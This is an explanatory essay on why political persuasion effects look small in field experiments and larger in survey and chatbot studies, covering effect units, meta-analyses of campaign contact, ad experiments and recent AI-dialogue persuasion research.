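# Why persuasion effects differ between field experiments and laboratory studies

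## Two kinds of persuasion experiment and how their results are measured

Political persuasion means changing what people think of a candidate, party or policy, rather than getting people who already agree to vote. Researchers test it with two broad kinds of experiment. In a field experiment, they randomize who receives a real campaign's ads, calls, mail or visits in the course of ordinary life. In a controlled study, they deliver the message themselves, in a laboratory or an online survey.

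Field experiments and survey experiments give very different impressions of how easily voters change their minds. In the field, contact from a campaign close to a US general election wins over about one voter in 800. In surveys, chatbots that argue with people move opponents several points on a 100-point scale. Anyone who wants to know what a persuasive chatbot could do to an election has to know which figure to use. The figures also measure different things. The first is the share of people who changed their choice, while the second is the change in average rating among only those who started out on the other side.

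### How the experiments work

In both kinds of experiment, researchers randomly assign each person to a treatment group, which gets the message, or a control group, which doesn't. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in party, age and interest in politics, and in traits nobody measured. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the message caused the difference. The difference in their average outcomes is the treatment effect.

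Often the control group also gets a message, but on an unrelated subject, which makes it a placebo group. *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, a survey experiment on people sceptical about climate change, gave each participant either one of 60 newspaper articles about the climate or one of two control articles. Everyone read something and answered the same questions, so only the content differed. In door-to-door experiments, if canvassers knock on every door in both groups and talk about, say, recycling at the placebo doors, researchers can also compare just the people in each group who answered the door.

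Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, sort the designs by where people receive the message. Laboratory experiments bring students or local residents into a controlled setting. Survey experiments randomize what people read or hear during a telephone or internet poll, often one with a nationally representative sample. Field experiments deliver the randomized message outside the laboratory. In natural experiments, analysts exploit an event they did not arrange, such as a government announcement. Survey experiments became popular because they seemed to offer both random assignment and a cross-section of the public. But external validity, the extent to which a causal finding holds elsewhere, also requires the message, setting and outcome to resemble their real counterparts, and Barabas and Jerit describe exposure in a survey experiment as "essentially forced".

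Field experiments are more realistic than laboratory studies but less precise. If a race is close and researchers ask each person one question after the campaign, they need about 39,000 people in each group to have the customary 80% chance of detecting a one-point change in vote share. Interviewing the same people beforehand reduces this number, because earlier answers predict most votes, but a single small field experiment that finds no effect is still weak evidence that there is none. For this reason, Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 existing field experiments in a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of many studies' results, and added nine of their own. Their best estimate of the effect on candidate choice in general elections is zero.

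### An old disagreement

Psychologists noticed a similar gap in the 1950s. Carl Hovland did much to make persuasion an experimental subject. From 1942 to 1945, he led about fifteen researchers who evaluated training programmes and films for American troops. After the war, he set up a programme at Yale that ran for over fifteen years (Shepard, 1998, *Carl Iver Hovland*). Its experiments varied one feature of a message at a time, such as the credibility of its source, the order of its arguments, or whether it gave one side or both.

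The size of an effect depended heavily on what the researchers measured, even when the audience was soldiers. According to a summary by the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), an American research body, the army's orientation films produced sizable gains in factual knowledge, more limited effects on opinions, and little or no effect on motivation.

Hovland (1959), in *Reconciling conflicting results derived from experimental and survey studies of attitude change*, took up the contradiction directly. In a number of experiments a third to a half of the audience, or more, had changed their opinions. Surveys of real audiences found hardly any change; the best-known study of a presidential campaign put the share of people whose political position it had changed at about 5%. Hovland argued that both results could be right, because the two methods observed different situations:

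- Experimenters have a captive audience. Outside, people choose what to read and listen to, and mostly choose what they already agree with.
- Experimenters tend to measure opinions soon after the message, while surveys may ask weeks or months later.
- Many experiments took place in classrooms, where the setting lends authority to whatever comes from the front of the room.
- Experimenters pick issues on which one message has some prospect of changing opinions. Surveys tend to ask about matters people care about and have long since settled, such as which party to vote for.
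- People who meet a message in ordinary life talk it over with friends and family, and those conversations have effects of their own.

This list includes most of the explanations that researchers discuss today. But Hovland, unlike researchers today, was comparing experiments with surveys that randomized nothing. Such surveys are poor at detecting persuasion because they compare people who report seeing a lot of a campaign with people who report seeing little, and these reports can be badly wrong. *New Perspectives and Evidence on Political Communication and Campaign Effects* (Iyengar and Simon, 2000) describes a set of experiments in which more than half the participants could not recall an ad they had been shown some 30 minutes earlier. Other people claim to have seen things they haven't, perhaps because following a campaign sounds public-spirited. These errors place some exposed people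 in the unexposed group and some unexposed people in the exposed group, which shrinks the estimated effect.

People who remember ads also differ from those who don't. In a 1992 election survey, respondents who recalled a negative ad were more likely to say they intended to vote. When researchers allowed for the possibility that interest in voting makes people remember ads, the relationship reversed. A sceptic in 1959 or 2000 could therefore have attributed much of the gap to bad surveys.

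Randomized field experiments avoid this problem because researchers know who was supposed to get an ad without relying on anyone's memory. They also weaken another old defence of campaigns, which Iyengar and Simon repeat, that persuasion is hard to detect because the two sides' messages offset each other. Kalla and Broockman point out that when a campaign contacts individual voters chosen at random, the opposing campaign can't aim its reply at those voters alone unless it knows who they are. Its ads therefore reach contacted and uncontacted voters equally. The ads may make every voter harder to persuade, but they can't cancel out a difference between the two groups. The effects in general elections were still near zero, so the gap needs an explanation other than faulty recall.

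### Receiving a message and accepting it

Hovland's list combines two things, whether a person receives a message and whether they then accept it. The political scientist John Zaller separated them in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), drawing on earlier work by William McGuire, a psychologist from Hovland's Yale programme. In Zaller's terms, a person receives a message if they come across it and take it in, and accepts it if they let it count in forming an opinion. Acceptance depends on whether the message fits what the person already believes and whether they notice when it doesn't. The chance of persuasion is the chance of receiving the message multiplied by the chance of accepting it once received.

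People who are more likely to receive a message tend to be less likely to accept it. Those who follow politics closely receive most of what campaigns put out, but they know enough to recognize an argument from the other side and resist it. People who ignore politics might be easy to persuade, but they seldom hear campaign messages. The table illustrates this with an invented population of three equal-sized groups, all facing the same message from the party they don't support.

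| Group | Chance of receiving | Chance of accepting once received | Persuaded in ordinary life | Persuaded if everyone receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow politics closely | 90% | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| Follow it a little | 50% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Ignore it | 10% | 80% | 8% | 80% |
| Average | 50% | | 12% | 43% |

In ordinary life, people who pay moderate attention to politics change their views most. When a study shows everyone the message, the largest change is among people who ignore politics, whom the message would otherwise almost never reach. The average change is more than three times as large in the study, although people's psychology is the same in both columns.

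Barabas and Jerit draw on Zaller to make a somewhat different prediction. They reason that if exposure limits persuasion, effects as large as those in a survey experiment should appear in real life only among highly attentive people. This is sensible for neutral facts in the news, which they studied, but less safe for partisan messages, because attentive people are also best equipped to reject them.

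### People targeted, people reached, people persuaded

The result of one experiment can be correctly reported as several different numbers. Suppose a campaign sends canvassers to a randomly chosen half of a list of voters, and they speak to half the people they try to reach. Afterwards, 40% of the control group and 41% of the treatment group support the candidate.

The effect per person targeted, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect, is 1 percentage point. It is the average over everyone the campaign tried to contact, including people who weren't home. A campaign would use this number to decide whether the canvass was worth the money.

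Half the treatment group never heard the message, however, so the whole one-point difference must have come from the other half. Dividing 1 point by 0.5 gives an effect of 2 percentage points per person reached, called the complier average causal effect. Comparing only the people who answered the door with the control group would mix the effect of the conversation with existing differences between people who are at home and willing to talk to strangers and people who aren't. Dividing avoids this problem because it starts from the difference between the full randomized groups. It assumes that the canvass had no effect on people it failed to reach. If some of those who answered persuaded their spouses, 2 points is too high.

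In a controlled study, nearly everyone assigned the message gets it, so the effect per person targeted is almost the same as the effect per person who received the message, and researchers seldom need to say which they mean. Comparing such a result with a field experiment's effect per person targeted means comparing a message that people have read with one that many of the people targeted never saw.

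Dividing by the share reached does not always make the figures comparable either. In the invented population above, the message persuades 12% of everyone in ordinary life and reaches 50%, so it persuades about 25% of the people it reaches. In the study with forced exposure, it persuades 43%. The figures still differ because they average over different people. In ordinary life, the message disproportionately reaches attentive and stubborn people.

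The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow added one more correction in a 2010 review, *Persuasion: Empirical Evidence*. A message can only win over people who do not agree with it yet, and there are more of them in some experiments than in others. Their persuasion rate takes this into account:

persuasion rate = (difference in outcome ÷ difference in exposure) ÷ share not already persuaded

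In the example the difference in outcome is 1 point, the difference in exposure is 0.5, and 60% of people did not support the candidate to begin with. So the rate is 1 ÷ 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 3.3%. Of the people who heard the message and were not already on the candidate's side, roughly one in thirty came over. (The control group's 40% stands in for the share who would have supported the candidate with no message at all, which is reasonable so long as nobody in the control group received it.)

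If 80% of the control group had already supported the candidate, the same one-point effect with the same reach would give a persuasion rate of 10%. The rate allows comparisons between a newspaper, a television channel and a canvass in places with very different levels of initial support, but it can make a trivial change in votes look impressive when few people remain to persuade. It also requires a yes-or-no outcome, such as a vote, and assumes that the message moved people in only one direction. If a message wins over 3% of its audience and annoys 2% into switching the other way, the rate reflects only the net 1%.

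### Ratings, standard deviations and comparison groups

Many controlled studies ask people for a rating rather than a choice. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of research on the kind of system behind chatbots, describes studies that usually ask how much people agree with a statement or support a policy, on a scale of several steps or a percentage scale. A change in the average rating has no fixed relation to a change in votes. Suppose a message raises everyone's rating of a candidate by 3 points out of 100, and people vote for the candidate if their rating is above 50. Only people who started between 47 and 50 would change their votes. They could be 5% of an electorate with many undecided voters, but almost nobody in a polarized one, where most ratings are near 0 or 100.

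Researchers often compare results across different scales by dividing each effect by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers are spread. For a yes-or-no outcome, the standard deviation is the square root of p × (1 − p), where p is the share saying yes. In a 50-50 race it is 0.5, so an effect of 0.02 standard deviations equals 0.01, or one percentage point. In a 90-10 race it is 0.3, so the same effect equals 0.6 of a percentage point. On a 0-to-100 rating with a standard deviation of 30, the effect equals 0.6 of a scale point.

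In the climate study, reading an article on climate change moved the sceptics by 0.072 standard deviations on an index of four outcomes, which would correspond to 3.6 percentage points on a question that splits people evenly. The outcomes were the belief that climate change is urgent, support for policies, action and a donation to a charity. Nearly all of the effect came from the belief, which rose by 0.230 standard deviations. The articles therefore look about three times as persuasive when measured by the belief alone as when measured by the index.

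Studies of AI persuasion are hard to combine because they measure different outcomes. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled seven studies whose outcomes included attitudes, intentions, compliance rates and people's own opinion of how persuasive a message was, which is a very different measure from a vote.

An effect given in percentage points can depend on the scale length used to calculate it. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports that arguments from an AI system shifted attitudes by 0.05 to 0.08 units, which it gives as 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Those percentages fit a scale 2 units long. But the measure of attitude change could run from −1.33 to 2, a span of 3.33 units, and the effects are 1.5 to 2.4% of that span. Neither version is wrong, but they differ by a factor of about 1.7, which is larger than the difference between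 many of the messages that researchers compare.

The comparison group matters just as much. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes some studies that compare people who read an AI's message with people who read none. In another study, people rated their views on a seven-point scale before and after reading a short argument. In a third, people debated either an AI or a human, and the researchers compared how far each group's views moved. The first design measures a treatment effect as persuasion research usually defines the term. The before-and-after change in the second includes the effect of anything else that makes people answer differently the second time, unless a control group also answers the questions twice. The debate design measures how much more persuasive the AI was than a human, and that difference could be zero even if both were very persuasive.

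### Effects on opponents

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, the AI argued against positions the participants already held, and the climate study recruited only sceptics. This is a reasonable way to study persuasion, since arguing with people who already agree teaches us little. But both studies therefore measured effects on people who disagreed at the outset rather than on the public as a whole.

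If opponents of a policy make up 45% of the electorate, and a message moves them 4 points on a 100-point scale of support and nobody else, the average effect is 1.8 points. Supporters might move too, but they have less room, since someone who rates the policy at 97 can go up by 3 at most. An opponent who moves from 10 to 14 still counts as an opponent in an election.

These corrections multiply. Suppose a message wins over 4% of opponents in a controlled study but has an effect of half a percentage point per person targeted in a field experiment. If the campaign reached only a quarter of its targets, the effect per person reached is 2 points. If half of those people were opponents and nobody else changed their mind, the effect among opponents is 4 points, so the eightfold gap between the two results comes entirely from the units.

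Even with the same corrections, the effect of campaign contact in general elections would be small. One voter in 800 is an eighth of a percentage point. If that figure counted everyone targeted and the same two corrections applied, the effect would be one point among opponents who heard the message, still well below what the chatbot studies report on their own scale. If the true effect is zero, as Kalla and Broockman think most likely, it would remain zero after the corrections.

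### Where a gap can come from

A difference between a field result and a controlled one can therefore have three sources, and they call for different treatment.

Differences in units are the easiest to deal with, at least in principle. They include all the differences described earlier that arithmetic can correct, which are whether a study measures effects on people targeted or people reached, on ratings or votes, and among opponents or everyone. Often the only obstacle is that a study does not report the numbers needed for the conversion, such as the share of people reached or the spread of the ratings.

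An artefact is an apparent effect, or part of one, that comes from how researchers ran, measured or reported a study rather than from a change of mind. For example, participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Artefacts also arise when journals publish large results more readily than small ones. Any part of a controlled result that is an artefact has no counterpart outside the study, so forecasts should exclude it.

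Real differences in conditions are cases where the message did change minds in the study but would have a smaller (or larger) effect elsewhere because the circumstances differ. Forced exposure is one example. If a survey requires people to read an argument and it convinces them, the effect is real, but campaigns can rarely force exposure in this way. Most of Hovland's explanations are of this kind. Barabas and Jerit cite work that proposes an "inflation parameter" to allow for how much easier it is to take in a message in the uncluttered setting of a survey question.

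A campaign gains nothing from a 2-point effect that is an artefact, however it uses the message, but it can gain 2 points from an effect that depends on people's full attention wherever it can get that attention. A chatbot that people choose to talk to may get more of it than a leaflet does. A single discount factor, the field effect divided by the controlled effect, is therefore of limited use. If a message persuades 4% of people in a survey and 1% in a campaign, the factor is 0.25, but it applies to another message only if the mix of artefact and circumstance is about the same.

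When researchers measure opinions a minute after the message, they record some real changes of mind that will fade by the following week, and perhaps some answers given out of politeness. To separate the two, they have to vary one thing at a time, for instance by asking the same people again later in a survey that seems unrelated to the first.

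## What field experiments on political campaigns find

Kalla and Broockman estimate that campaign contact in the last two months before a US general election wins over one voter in 800, an effect of 0.13 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.29 to 0.55, which roughly means that the data are compatible with any true effect in that range. On the most optimistic reading, a campaign would win over about one voter in 175.

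### Pooling the existing studies

Kalla and Broockman started their meta-analysis with a list of studies from an earlier methods article, circulated it on several academic mailing lists and asked most of the studies' authors what was missing. They also found at least five experiments that had shown no effect and had never been written up. The collection covers canvassing, phone calls, mail, leaflets, online ads and television. Most of the studies are randomized, and the rest use another credible method to estimate causal effects. Where researchers emphasized an effect in a subgroup they had not planned to examine, the meta-analysis uses the average effect for everyone, because anyone who checks enough subgroups will find one that seems to respond.

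Where the data allowed, the estimates are effects per person reached. In Wisconsin in 2008, for example, support for the candidate was 1.9 points lower among voters assigned to a canvass than in the control group. Canvassers reached about a fifth of the people on their list, so the effect per person reached was −9.4 points, with an interval from −19.8 to 1.0. Dividing by the share reached magnifies the noise along with the effect, so some of the canvassing estimates look extreme (one is −30 points). But with this adjustment, low contact rates can't explain why the average is near zero, which would otherwise be the most obvious explanation.

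That reasoning works for canvassing and phone calls, but less well for mail, because nobody knows who read it. According to Kalla and Broockman's appendix, most mail estimates include everyone the campaign wrote to, even people who threw the leaflet away. Some television estimates are effects per 1,000 rating points, which is enough advertising to give the average viewer about ten chances to see an ad. Inattention could still partly explain the estimated effect of zero for both mail and television.

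| Contact and election | Estimate (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General elections, last two months, existing studies | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| The same period, personal contact only, new studies added | 0.58 | −0.50 to 1.66 |
| The same period, mail, ads and leaflets | 0.28 | −0.27 to 0.83 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |
| Primaries | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |

Campaigns clearly persuade people on ballot measures, where voters see no party label beside each option. Kalla and Broockman also describe the effects in primaries as clear and significant, but the interval for primaries includes zero. Three of the seven primary estimates come from one race for county commissioner, and their effects of 18 to 42 points are too large to take at face value. The most precise primary study, a mail experiment, found an effect of 1.4 points, with an interval from 0.6 to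 2.2. Campaigns therefore probably persuade voters in primaries, but the average size of the effect is very uncertain.

The average effect of zero for general elections also depends heavily on one study, a mail experiment by the political scientist Alan Gerber that compared official results ward by ward in a congressional race. A meta-analysis gives more weight to more precise studies, and this one is far more precise than the others. The widths of the published intervals suggest that it carries about three quarters of the weight. The race was not typical, because the incumbent faced a very weak opponent who did not actively campaign. Without this experiment, the same calculation gives an average effect of about 0.5 points, with an interval from roughly −0.4 to 1.3. That is still a small effect, but the data no longer rule out an effect of one point.

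Most of the studies rely on surveys, and people may misreport their votes. Kalla and Broockman therefore looked separately at experiments that compared official results between randomly chosen areas, and found an average effect of −0.02 points. Gerber's mail experiment has the most weight in this average too. Most of the remaining weight belongs to a 2016 experiment on presidential television ads, which used county returns and found an effect of −0.39 points, with an interval from −2.15 to 1.37. So it is unlikely that surveys are missing an effect of mail, but these experiments provide little evidence about canvassing. Official results can show persuasion, as in a mail experiment that randomized precincts and found clear effects on nine of twelve ballot measures, mostly of two or three points.

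### The nine new canvassing studies

The earlier evidence was weakest on personal contact, the method most people would expect to work best. Eight estimates from the last two months of a campaign averaged −2 points, with a standard error of 1.7, so the true average effect could have been anything from a modest success to a serious backfire. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran nine more studies in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, an affiliate of the main US labour federation. Working America paid for the studies, and the two researchers advised it without pay.

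The experiments kept the canvass and the survey separate. The organization's research division invited voters by mail to take an online survey with dozens of questions on political, social and cultural subjects. Canvassers then visited the people who had enrolled. Every visit began the same way, and after the canvasser had identified the voter, the conversation turned either to the candidates or to an unrelated placebo subject. The research division later invited everyone the canvassers had spoken to, in both groups, to take follow-up surveys.

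The placebo visits let the researchers compare only people who had answered the door, which made the estimates much more precise. Respondents also had no obvious reason to connect the survey with the canvasser, so they had little incentive to give answers that would please the canvasser.

Canvassers followed a conventional political script. They asked voters which issue mattered most to them and whom they planned to vote for, introduced their organization as independent of the parties, and then compared the candidates' records on the chosen issue. The script did not include the longer exchange of personal stories used in deep canvassing.

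Four of the randomized experiments, in Ohio, North Carolina, Florida and Missouri, measured effects in the last two months of the 2016 campaign. Their combined estimate was −0.005 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.020. In an evenly divided race, this is a shift of a quarter of a percentage point away from the campaign's preferred candidate, with a 95% interval from about −2.2 to 1.7 points.

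Incompetent canvassing is not a plausible explanation, because the same organization raised support for its candidate by about 11 percentage points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary, and its visits in North Carolina in 2016 increased turnout by nearly two points. Some of its canvassing months before an election also persuaded voters at first.

Combining the new studies with the old ones gives the 0.58-point estimate in the table. Kalla and Broockman call this no substantive effect, and zero is well inside the interval. So is an effect of 1.5 points, however, which would mean three extra votes for every 200 conversations. The results exclude the large effects that consultants like to advertise, but not smaller ones that a campaign manager would pay for.

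### Digital advertising on a large scale

Most of these experiments vary a single contact, which one pollster compared to testing whether one potato chip affects people's health. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) instead tested an entire advertising programme. Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, spent $8.9 million on social media ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states over the eight months before the 2020 presidential election. Before the programme started, it randomly chose a group of voters who would see none of its ads.

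The analysis covers about 1.7 million voters in the treatment group and 288,000 in the control group. Acronym had chosen people whom its models placed in the middle on support for Trump and who mostly paid little attention to politics. Facebook matched 60% of the treatment group to accounts, and those people received an average of 754 ad impressions each. An impression means only that an ad appeared on the screen. About 1% of the promoted news ads led to a click, and just over half of the videos played for at least two seconds.

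The programme changed turnout by −0.06 percentage points per person targeted, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.17. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 among those who leaned towards Trump. This contrast is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The difference is barely distinguishable from zero, and Aggarwal and colleagues had originally planned to compare registered supporters of the parties. They switched to modelled support for Trump because registration data were missing for 72% of the sample, and they registered the change after seeing early voting data but before seeing final turnout.

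More importantly, the experiment measured whether people voted, because US voter records do not show whom they voted for. It could not have detected ads that moved people from Trump to Biden without affecting their turnout. It therefore did not test whether digital ads persuade, although it is often taken as proof that they don't.

In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) measured vote choice through surveys. The usual procedure is to add ads, but Meta, which owns both platforms, removed every political ad from the feeds of randomly chosen participants for the last six weeks before the 2020 election and replaced them with non-political ads. The experiments included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Participants knew that researchers might alter their feeds, but not that the study was about ads.

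The average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 political ads a week, although half saw nine or fewer. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarization, turnout, donations, or opinions of Trump. Allcott and colleagues can rule out effects on the Trump vote of more than 2.7 net votes per 100 people, equivalent to between one and two people in 100 switching sides. They report this limit as 0.027 "percentage points", but their measure counts a vote for Trump as 1 and a vote for Biden as −1, so the unit is net votes per person.

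The overall average could also hide effects that cancel out, because Democrats mostly saw Democratic ads and Republicans mostly saw Republican ones. When Allcott and colleagues counted votes for each person's own party, they found that Facebook ads had gained that party 2.0 net votes per 100 users, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.2, just short of the usual standard for significance. If the estimate is right, six weeks of ads had the same effect as one user in 100 changing sides, on top of any effect of television and the rest of the campaign.

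Earlier digital experiments are even less precise. Allcott and colleagues compare their results with those of five others, which tested ads in a US state legislative race, a Florida congressional race, a Texas primary, a Berlin state election and Mexican municipal elections. Four of the five estimates are positive, which suggests a small gain for the advertiser, but none is statistically distinguishable from zero. The Mexican estimate is the largest, at 23 votes per 1,000 impressions compared with less than one in each of the others, but it is also the most uncertain.

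The purpose of online ads also matters. Under a broad definition of presidential advertising, 46% of the presidential ads shown to the Facebook control group asked for donations and only 26% tried to persuade. Independents saw the fewest of these ads. An experiment that removes such ads, many of them fundraising appeals to committed supporters, is a good test of online campaigning as it was practised in 2020 but a poor test of what persuasive ads could do if campaigns showed them to undecided voters.

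### Television advertising and vote share

Campaigns spend the largest share of their money on television, but few experiments have tested its effects because campaigns can't easily withhold broadcast ads from individual households. In *Political Advertising and Election Results* (2018), the economists Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti instead compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a boundary between television markets. People in these counties are often much alike, but they can see very different numbers of ads in a presidential election when only one of the markets includes a battleground state.

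Spenkuch and Toniatti, in *Political Advertising and Election Results* (2018), found that advertising in the elections of 2004 to 2012 had almost no effect on total turnout but did affect vote shares. When a party's advertising advantage grew by one standard deviation, its lead grew by about half a percentage point. Their evidence suggests that much of this came from a change in which party's supporters voted. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), studied contests for many offices from 2000 to 2018. They found much larger effects in races for lower offices than for president, and concluded that the ads worked mainly by persuading people.

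Nobody randomized the ads in either study, so both depend on the assumption that the counties would otherwise have voted alike. But they don't contradict the 2016 television experiment, whose interval easily includes half a point. They are also better suited to detecting an effect of that size, because they cover the accumulated advertising of whole campaigns over several elections. In another experiment, researchers tested television ads for Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, and found a gain of more than five points per 1,000 rating points, which had vanished a week later. The ads ran months before the general election.

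### The French canvassing experiment

The best evidence against a general rule that campaign persuasion has zero effect comes from France. About 80,000 volunteers knocked on five million doors for François Hollande, the Socialist candidate, in the 2012 presidential campaign. Pons (2018), in *Will a Five-Minute Discussion Change Your Mind?*, randomized precincts rather than individuals so that he could use official results to measure how people voted. He was one of the three national directors of the field campaign.

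Visits had no effect on turnout but raised Hollande's share of the vote by 3.24 points in the first round and 2.75 in the second, according to *The Impact of Personal Conversations on Voter Behavior in France*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL. Most of the first-round gain was matched by losses among right-wing candidates, chiefly the incumbent, Nicolas Sarkozy. The gains were smaller in later elections, at 0.94 and 0.73 points in the two rounds of the parliamentary elections about a month later and 0.37 points in the 2014 European elections.

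These estimates appear to describe a precinct where canvassers knocked on every door, since Pons multiplied them by the share of French doors knocked to get the national effect. By that calculation, canvassing accounted for a quarter of Hollande's margin of victory, which was a little over three points. It therefore added about 0.4 points to his national vote share and took the same amount from his opponent's.

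Local canvassers followed their assigned list of precincts in only 791 of 3,260 territories, and the published effects come from those territories alone. J-PAL reports no significant effect on any outcome when all 3,260 are included.

Leaving out a whole territory does not in itself make the comparison unfair, because it removes both treatment and control precincts. In territories where canvassers went wherever they liked, the two groups received similar treatment, so including them would dilute any effect. But the result describes only places with unusually disciplined local campaigns, and it would be more convincing if the researchers had chosen the territories before anyone knew how the canvassers would behave.

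The French effect is too large to be ordinary variation around the US average. It is about three points per door knocked, well above the upper limit of 1.66 points per person reached in the American studies. The French effect per person reached would be even larger, since many doors must have stayed shut. Pons, quoted in The Journalist's Resource's *Door-to-door canvassing campaigns can sway voter decisions*, suggests that France may differ because most of the voters had never had a canvasser at the door, and because a system with many parties produces weaker party loyalties and more frequent changes of mind.

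The second explanation has some independent support. *Study finds political campaigns may change the choices of voters* (2023) summarizes research by Pons and a colleague on 62 elections. It reports that far fewer voters change their minds in the last two months of a campaign in the United States than in Canada, Germany, New Zealand or the other democracies in the sample.

Results for canvassing elsewhere in Europe are mixed. Cantoni and Pons (2020), in *Do Interactions with Candidates Increase Voter Support and Participation?*, randomly assigned 26,000 Italian voters to visits from council candidates, visits from canvassers, or no visit before the 2014 municipal elections. Candidates won votes in the precincts they canvassed, but only from other candidates on their own list, so the party gained no votes.

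### Campaigns that found persuadable voters

Some US campaigns have persuaded voters close to a general election by choosing their audience with unusual care. Before the 2008 Senate election in Oregon, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters to find those who shared its position. Many didn't realize that the Republican incumbent was not consistently on their side. The group mailed a correction to a random selection of these voters, and support for his opponent rose by 3.9 points (interval 1.2 to 6.6). The tactic requires a candidate who disagrees with his own supporters on an issue they care about, and voters who answer surveys, which most do not.

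Working America used its early experiments in 2016 to learn which voters responded, then redirected its canvassers. In North Carolina, it distributed leaflets criticizing the Republican governor over a law restricting which public bathrooms transgender people could use. Black voters seemed to react favourably and white voters unfavourably, so the organization dropped many white voters from its lists. It had not foreseen this difference, and the average effect would have concealed it, because opposite reactions can average out to zero.

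Kalla and Broockman's *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, written for a general audience, puts the gain from such targeting at 5.6 extra votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race and 9.3 in another state's Senate race. Their journal article reports smaller effects. After the change of targets, canvassing for the presidential race in Ohio had an estimated effect of 2.75 points (interval 0.30 to 5.20). In the North Carolina Senate race, the estimate was 2.5 points, and the interval included zero.

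These later figures also come from a nonrandomized comparison, between changes in opinion among voters who spoke to a canvasser and changes among voters who did not. The comparison relies on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. Kalla and Broockman warn that the successes may be flukes. Contacting only independents, an obvious shortcut, did not work reliably in their experiments. Their results are therefore encouraging for campaigns that can afford large experiments of their own but not much use to other campaigns.

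### Small effects and close races

An effect too small for an experiment to detect can still decide an election. One race in the meta-analysis, for a seat in Pennsylvania's House of Representatives, was decided by 28 votes. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so 15 converts would have reversed the result. At one convert per 800 people contacted, that would have taken 12,000 conversations in a district where about 23,000 people voted. A campaign therefore needs either enormous reach or an extremely close race to benefit from effects this small.

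A campaign could reasonably keep buying cheap ads even if no researcher had detected their effect. On the broader definition of presidential advertising, Allcott and colleagues estimate that $1,000 of Facebook ads produced about 14 net votes, with an interval from slightly below zero to 30. Using Spenkuch and Toniatti's work, they estimate six for the same spending on television. Repeated contacts might also have a larger combined effect than any single contact, although a voter's tenth leaflet may not work as well as the first.

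The experiments measure only the part of campaigning that can differ between the treatment and control groups. Both groups choose between the same candidates, who hold the same positions and receive the same news coverage. If a candidate abandons an unpopular policy, or if an ad becomes a news story, both groups hear about it, so comparing them doesn't measure its effect. The experiments also can't measure the effect of a campaign's overall message, which both groups hear repeated in speeches and debates. Kalla and Broockman suggest that a party could test such effects by randomly assigning entire strategies to different legislative districts.

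## What controlled studies of ads and chatbots find

Presidential ads have little effect on people's views even when researchers make sure people watch them. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 survey experiments during the 2016 US campaign, testing 49 ads on about 34,000 people. Participants watched either campaign ads or a car insurance commercial, then answered questions. On average, the ads changed ratings of the candidate they were about by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They changed vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

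So controlled studies don't always find large effects. In these experiments everyone saw the ad and nobody had time to forget it, yet the effects were close to those in field experiments. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck also checked whether effects were large in some cases despite the small average. Attack ads and positive ads had similar effects, as did ads in battleground states and elsewhere, and Democrats, Republicans and independents had similarly small responses. Effects were also small in the primaries, where field experiments have tended to find more persuasion.

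Campaigns test their own ads in much the same way before they buy airtime. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analysed the complete archive of one testing platform, which held 146 experiments on 617 ads by 51 campaigns in 2018 and 2020, with more than 500,000 respondents. Because the archive includes every test, selective publication can't have inflated the results. The differences in how well the ads worked were small, but they matter to a campaign that can show its best ad to millions of people. Common theories about what makes an ad persuasive did little to predict which ads would do well.

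### Chatbots and candidates

The best-known chatbot study also examined the hard case of a US presidential election. For *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,306 Americans in the months before the 2024 vote. Participants rated their preference from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). They chose the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them from a list of 19, and wrote a few sentences about it and about how the candidates compared. The researchers gave these answers to a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for Harris or Trump. After three rounds of messages, participants rated the candidates again.

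Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot for about six minutes moved 3.9 points towards Harris. Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved 2.3 points towards Trump.

Both figures are before-and-after changes among people who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate. The experiment had no control group, so the randomized comparison is between the two chatbots. People who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot ended up 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who talked to the pro-Harris one, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 3.7. If the two chatbots were equally effective, each moved the average participant by about 1.4 points. This average is lower than the figures for opponents because people who already backed the chatbot's candidate moved less.

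Lin and colleagues also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day. The share choosing Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher after the pro-Harris chatbot than after the pro-Trump one, and the share choosing Trump was 2.2 points higher after the pro-Trump chatbot. Both figures again compare two opposing treatments, and they include some mobilization because the chatbots encouraged their own candidate's supporters to vote.

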